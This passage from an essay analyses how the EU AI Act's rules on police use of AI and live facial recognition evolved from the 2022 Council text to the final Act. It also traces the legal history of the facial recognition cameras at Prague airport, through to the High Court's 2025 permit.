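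Confidentiality is a weaker argument here than for operational data, because an entry in the register would have contained the system's name, maker and purpose, not the names of suspects. An entry might still have helped criminals learn which tools a force had, but the Council could have addressed that concern with a section open only to supervisors.

The Council's text contains similar exemptions for tests outside the sandboxes. Makers do not have to register tests of police and migration systems, and police may test a system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its result may have a negative effect on those people.

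National authorities that oversee police systems can still demand the technical documentation, but if the police built the system themselves, the documents stay on police premises and only staff with security clearance may see them. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents. The secrecy therefore mainly affects journalists, researchers and the people the systems scan, who cannot complain about a system unless they know it exists.

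The governments also removed three uses from the high-risk list: the detection of deep fakes by police, checks on whether travel documents are genuine, and crime analytics, which Slovenia had already struck out. The covering note gives no reason for choosing these three. Suppliers would no longer have to test or document such software under the Act unless another entry on the list covers its use. A deep fake detector remains high-risk if police use it to judge whether a video is reliable evidence. Crime analytics remains high-risk if it profiles individuals, but not if it only looks for patterns among burglaries. Nothing left on the list clearly covers document checks.

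In a submission to the Commission, EDRi (2021) asked for a ban on AI in law enforcement that purports to predict future behaviour, and the October letter repeated the demand. The Council kept such predictions about individuals legal but high-risk. Recital 38 says accuracy and transparency are especially important in policing, which is a reason to regulate these systems but does not address the call to ban them.

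The letter's signatories also objected to Article 6(3), under which a listed system is not high-risk if its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. They feared that makers would decide this for themselves. The Council wanted to spare systems that were unlikely to do serious harm, and recital 32 gives translation software as an example. A maker could hardly call a face match that leads to an arrest "purely accessory", but might make that claim for software that only sorts tips from the public.

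### The police group that claimed credit

Police forces had campaigned for such changes. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions from the Act. Statewatch's 2025 report *Automating Authority* describes a less visible effort by the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. According to a document that Statewatch obtained, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". The changes listed concern the definition, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting, and exceptions to the duty to publish which AI systems police use or develop.

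The document does not prove that the board changed any government's mind. A lobby group has good reason to exaggerate its success, and interior ministries could have raised the fingerprint problem without help. Still, the list closely matches the Czech drafts. The October draft alone restored "remote" because of fingerprints and removed police systems from the public register. Police agencies have no formal role in negotiating EU laws. Statewatch finds their lobbying unsurprising but objects that the public could not know about it. The eleven organisations had argued their position in an open letter, and the governments sided with the police on the register.

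## The final Act, the Pirate vote against it and the Prague airport cameras, 2023 to 2026

The European Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, six months after the Council. It deleted the exceptions for live facial recognition that the Commission had proposed and the Council had widened, so that nobody, including police forces and shopping centres, could use real-time identification in a publicly accessible space. Police could search recordings only with a judge's permission, and only over a specific serious crime that had already happened. Parliament also wanted to ban software that predicts offending from a person's profile or criminal record. It kept the Commission's military exclusion, which did not mention national security, unchanged.

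Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) for the Pirate Party, called the vote "a historic success for the civil rights movement" in European Pirates' *Historic vote* (2023). A proposal to ban automated surveillance of people's behaviour failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions.

Negotiators agreed on the final law on 8 December 2023, under the Spanish presidency. Parliament gave up its full ban, and the governments accepted narrower exceptions and more safeguards.

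### The final wording

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans police from using live identification, with three exceptions. It omits most of what the governments had added to those exceptions in 2022.

| | Council text, December 2022 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Specific potential victims of crime | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons |
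| Threats | Specific and substantial threats to critical infrastructure, life, health or safety; any terrorist attack | Specific, substantial and imminent threats to life or safety; a genuine and present, or genuine and foreseeable, terrorist threat |
| Criminal cases | Any "natural person"; 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, or any other specified offence from five years | Suspects only; 16 listed offences with a maximum of at least four years |
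| Emergencies | Request approval without undue delay; stop if refused | Request approval within 24 hours; stop and delete everything if refused |

Police therefore once again cannot use live facial recognition cameras to look for the burglar at the railway station. Ordinary burglary is not among the 16 offences, even if the suspect has committed thirty of them. The list is closed, so a parliament cannot add shoplifting by raising its maximum sentence.

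The wording is looser on missing persons and terrorist attacks. Police could search for missing people who are not potential victims of crime, such as a patient who has wandered out of a hospital. A terrorist attack can be "foreseeable" without being imminent, which partly preserves the Council's version.

Before police use a live biometric identification system, they must register it and assess its effect on fundamental rights. They must also report each use to the national data protection and market surveillance authorities. Article 5(2) allows them to use the system only to confirm "the identity of the specifically targeted individual".

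Parliament got less than it had asked for on searches of recordings. Police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after the search begins, and the search must be linked to an offence, a threat or a missing person. But the Act sets no minimum seriousness for the offence, and police need no approval when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts.

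The governments kept much of the secrecy they had wanted. The final Act requires police to register their high-risk systems after all, but in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and national supervisors can see. It also defines sensitive operational data, which the Council's text did not, as data about police work whose disclosure "could jeopardise the integrity of criminal proceedings". This definition favours the narrow reading of the exemption, because a report that a face-matching system confuses certain women would rarely endanger a trial if it left out names and places. The exemption from the two-person check on matches survived almost unchanged.

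The governments largely won on national security. Article 2(3) provides that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The final text kept the words "regardless of the type of entity" and the paragraph on output from abroad.

Restoring the word "exclusively" is a real concession, because an operation against both a spy and a gang of car thieves should now fall under the Act. However, a recital still lets intelligence services use a police system for purely national security work without meeting any of the Act's duties for that use.

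Article 5(1)(c) kept Slovenia's extension of the social scoring ban to private companies. Parliament made small additions, so the ban also covers the scoring of groups and scores based on characteristics that a system has "inferred". The accompanying recital protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose "in accordance with Union and national law". Since Union law includes the AI Act, a public body would struggle to argue that a national statute exempts its scoring scheme from the ban.

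In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus" law amending the Act, mainly to delay the duties on high-risk systems. It would leave these three clauses unchanged.

### The Pirates and the Czech government

Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate MEP, wrote the opinion on the Act for Parliament's culture and education committee. When the lead committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024, he complained in the European Pirates' *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* (2024) that "the national governments managed to cripple the AI Act". He praised the ban on social scoring and his own success in getting stricter rules for software that watches students during online exams, but he would not vote for the law.

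A month later, on the day of the final vote, the Pirate MEPs announced that they would vote against the Act. Kolaja told European Pirates (2024) that the governments had "inserted a section that de facto creates a legal framework for widespread snooping". Parliament adopted the Act by 523 votes to 46.

This is a fair description of the trilogue, because Parliament's text had no exceptions and the governments insisted on some. It is not a fair history of the clause, because the Commission had proposed exceptions in 2021 and the final ones are in most respects narrower than those the governments agreed under Czech chairmanship.

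Breyer went further in his February statement. He pointed out that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the offences on the Act's list, and argued that governments could therefore justify permanent live surveillance of any public space in Europe. The Act is stricter than that, because it requires approval for each use and limits on time, place and people. Whether those limits would hold depends on how judges apply them. He also objected that police could run facial recognition on recordings "even for petty offences". He was right about this, because the rule on recordings doesn't require the offence to reach any level of seriousness.

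Ivan Bartoš, a member of Kolaja's party, had called the Council's text "a delicate balance" when ministers adopted it in December 2022. In 2024 he credited Czechia with winning unanimous support for it. He had brokered the deal as chair, and a chair has to defend a text that every government can accept. His remarks are therefore poor evidence of what he himself thought police should be able to do with live cameras.

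His party, the Czech Pirate Party, supports Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance. Kolaja and Breyer also support it individually.

After its presidency ended, the Czech government backed France on the national security exclusion and resisted a full ban on predictive policing. The final Act bans only some predictive policing. ČTÚ, the Czech telecommunications regulator, says the ban covers predictions based purely on profiling and personal characteristics, with no link to a specific investigation. Police may still use software that combines a profile with other evidence, which Parliament's version would have prevented.

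### The cameras at Prague airport

Prague's Václav Havel Airport had live facial recognition years before the Act. The government first approved it in 2015, for the transit areas. According to Biometric Update's *Expanded use of facial recognition at Prague international airport approved*, the project cost $7.8 million, and the interior ministry, the finance ministry and the domestic intelligence service shared the cost.

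Sources differ on when police began using facial recognition at Prague airport. EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* gives 2018, while Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* gives 2019. Úřad vlády ČR's *Předkládací zpráva*, a government paper apparently from 2019, refers to a trial operation, which may explain the difference.

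The same paper proposed moving 45 cameras from the transit area, where distances, angles and light were poor, to the airport's public halls. Biometric Update reported the change as an increase from 100 cameras to 145. Either way, the system now covered people who were not travelling, such as those meeting a relative.

The software converts each face into a set of numbers, known as a bio-index, and compares it with a police database of wanted or missing people. Police told Radio Prague International that between its launch and the end of June 2025 it led them to 155 people under arrest warrants, detention orders or prison sentences. (CNN Prima News gives a police figure of more than 160.)

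That is about one person every two weeks. Some of these people would presumably have got through otherwise, especially those with altered documents. But the figure doesn't include false matches. Suppose 40,000 people a day pass the cameras and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Officers would get four false alarms a day, or 56 in the two weeks it takes to find one wanted person, so 98 per cent of all alarms would be wrong. Breyer's claim in 2023 that false alarm rates can reach 99 per cent may therefore be true even of fairly accurate software. At that rate, somebody has to check each match before an officer stops a passenger.

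The figure also does not specify the offences. A man who failed to report to prison after being sentenced for not paying child support could be one of the 155, even though that offence is not on the final Act's list.

Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), a Czech digital rights group and member of EDRi, complained to the national data protection authority. IuRe had argued since 2021 that police could process biometric data only if a specific law explicitly allowed it. According to *10 A 23/2023*, a judgment on justice.cz, someone went to court after the authorities refused part of their request for details of the system. The claimant argued that the details would help people judge whether the cameras were legal.

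The data protection authority (ÚOOÚ) took almost four years to complete its inspection. It concluded that the police had no explicit legal basis, according to the legal news site EPRAVO.CZ in its account of the authority's annual report. In that report, *Výroční zpráva 2025*, the authority's chair lists the airport cameras among serious breaches of data protection rules.

The interior ministry had meanwhile drafted a law to legalise the system. According to Trojánek's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*, written for IuRe, the first version was not limited to airports, and the ministry narrowed it only after civil society groups objected. The cabinet approved the bill in September 2024 and cut the storage of unrecognised faces from 90 days to 30. Bartoš was still in the cabinet, but the decision was collective and does not show which side he took. The Czech parliament passed the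 bill in 2025, apparently as *Zákon č. 230/2025 Sb* (Sbírka zákonů, 2025), dated 11 June.

The Act's bans, however, had applied since 2 February 2025, as AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) explains. In January the State Security Council (Bezpečnostní rada státu), a government committee, was still discussing the extension of the airport system, according to its *Usnesení Bezpečnostní rady státu ze dne 7. ledna 2025 č. 8* (2025). Police kept the cameras running for six more months without court approval. EDRi calls this illegal, and a defence is hard to see, since Czechia had no national law on live identification when the bans took effect.

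Police switched the system off on 1 August 2025, citing the new Czech law, which requires permission from the presiding judge of the High Court in Prague. The AI Act's rules on penalties began to apply the next day.

### The High Court's permit

The system's administrator requested that permission in December 2025, and the court granted it the same month. This was the first time anyone had applied Article 5 in practice, according to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*.

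The application divided the airport into two zones. One lies beyond the security or border checks and includes the cameras in the automatic passport gates. The other covers the arrivals and departures halls, where the system identifies people only in certain places. According to EPRAVO.CZ's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), the judges accepted that the system interferes with privacy, but found a particularly pressing public interest in spotting dangerous people at an international airport. They reasoned that extra physical checks and random searches would intrude far more, and that ordinary recordings and border checks would not identify people quickly enough.

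The safeguards are substantial. The system has no internet connection, a trained member of staff assesses each match, and the cameras are kept away from rest and shopping areas. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that the permit can last up to 12 months and that the system stores data for 90 days. Either the cabinet's cut to 30 days was not kept, or the two figures refer to different data.

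Part of the court's reasoning is less convincing. It described the system as targeted detection rather than blanket recognition. That is true of the alerts, but the software has to measure the face of everyone who walks past to find one wanted man. Judge Roman Horáček also noted that the cameras' mere presence could deter crime, but general deterrence is not among the purposes Article 5 permits.

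The exact length of the permit is secret, partly because of the work of the intelligence services. If those services use the cameras purely for national security, they need no permit under the Act.

### One permit for "each use"

Article 5(3) requires approval for "each use" of a live system. The High Court approved a standing system for a period of months, to look for suspects, missing people and victims, and to prevent threats and terrorist attacks.

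The Act does not define what counts as a single use, which supports the court's position. It requires limits on time, place and people, and a permit can set all three. There is also a practical argument, since a fugitive may turn up at any hour and cameras that police switch on only after a fresh application will usually miss him. In addition, many people are in the police database because a judge has already ordered their arrest.

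The rest of Article 5 makes this reading difficult. The judge must find the use in question necessary and proportionate. In December 2025 no judge could make that finding about a suspect whom police would add to the database the following June. An arrest warrant does not supply the finding, because the judge who signed it was not deciding whether to scan tens of thousands of travellers. The Act also lets police use a live system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual".

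IuRe had raised the same objection to the bill. Trojánek warned that it allowed a court to authorise "predefined categories of persons", so virtually anyone could end up in the database. That is an exaggeration if the court enforces the Act's list of offences. Pitterlingová's *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport* says the permit limits the processing to "a narrowly defined group of persons". But police, rather than a judge, decide from day to day who belongs to that group.

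IuRe has the better argument on the wording. A permit would fit the Act better if it covered a list of named people and police had to return to the judge to add names, except in urgent cases, when they could use the emergency procedure. That would be slower and would probably catch fewer people. The EU's Court of Justice could still accept the Czech approach. But without a valid permit, the airport system would look much like a banned practice described in *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in which police cameras look for wanted people in a shopping mall.

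Jan Vobořil of IuRe expects the rules for airports to spread to other public spaces, and he worries that somebody could misuse the stored bio-indexes if security failed. The ministry's first draft partly supports his prediction. So far, though, the law has held outside airports. Trojánek (2026), in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, reports that the football club Slavia Prague wanted to switch on facial recognition at its stadium in 2026 after trouble with fans in May, but backed down, probably for fear of heavy fines.

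In late February 2026 the airport cameras were still off, but police were preparing to restart them and promised to announce the timing in advance. In September Trojánek was still describing the shutdown as temporary. If the permit ran from the ruling, it expires in December 2026 at the latest. The police would then need a new permit, and the court would have to consider how well the system had worked and what its effects had been.
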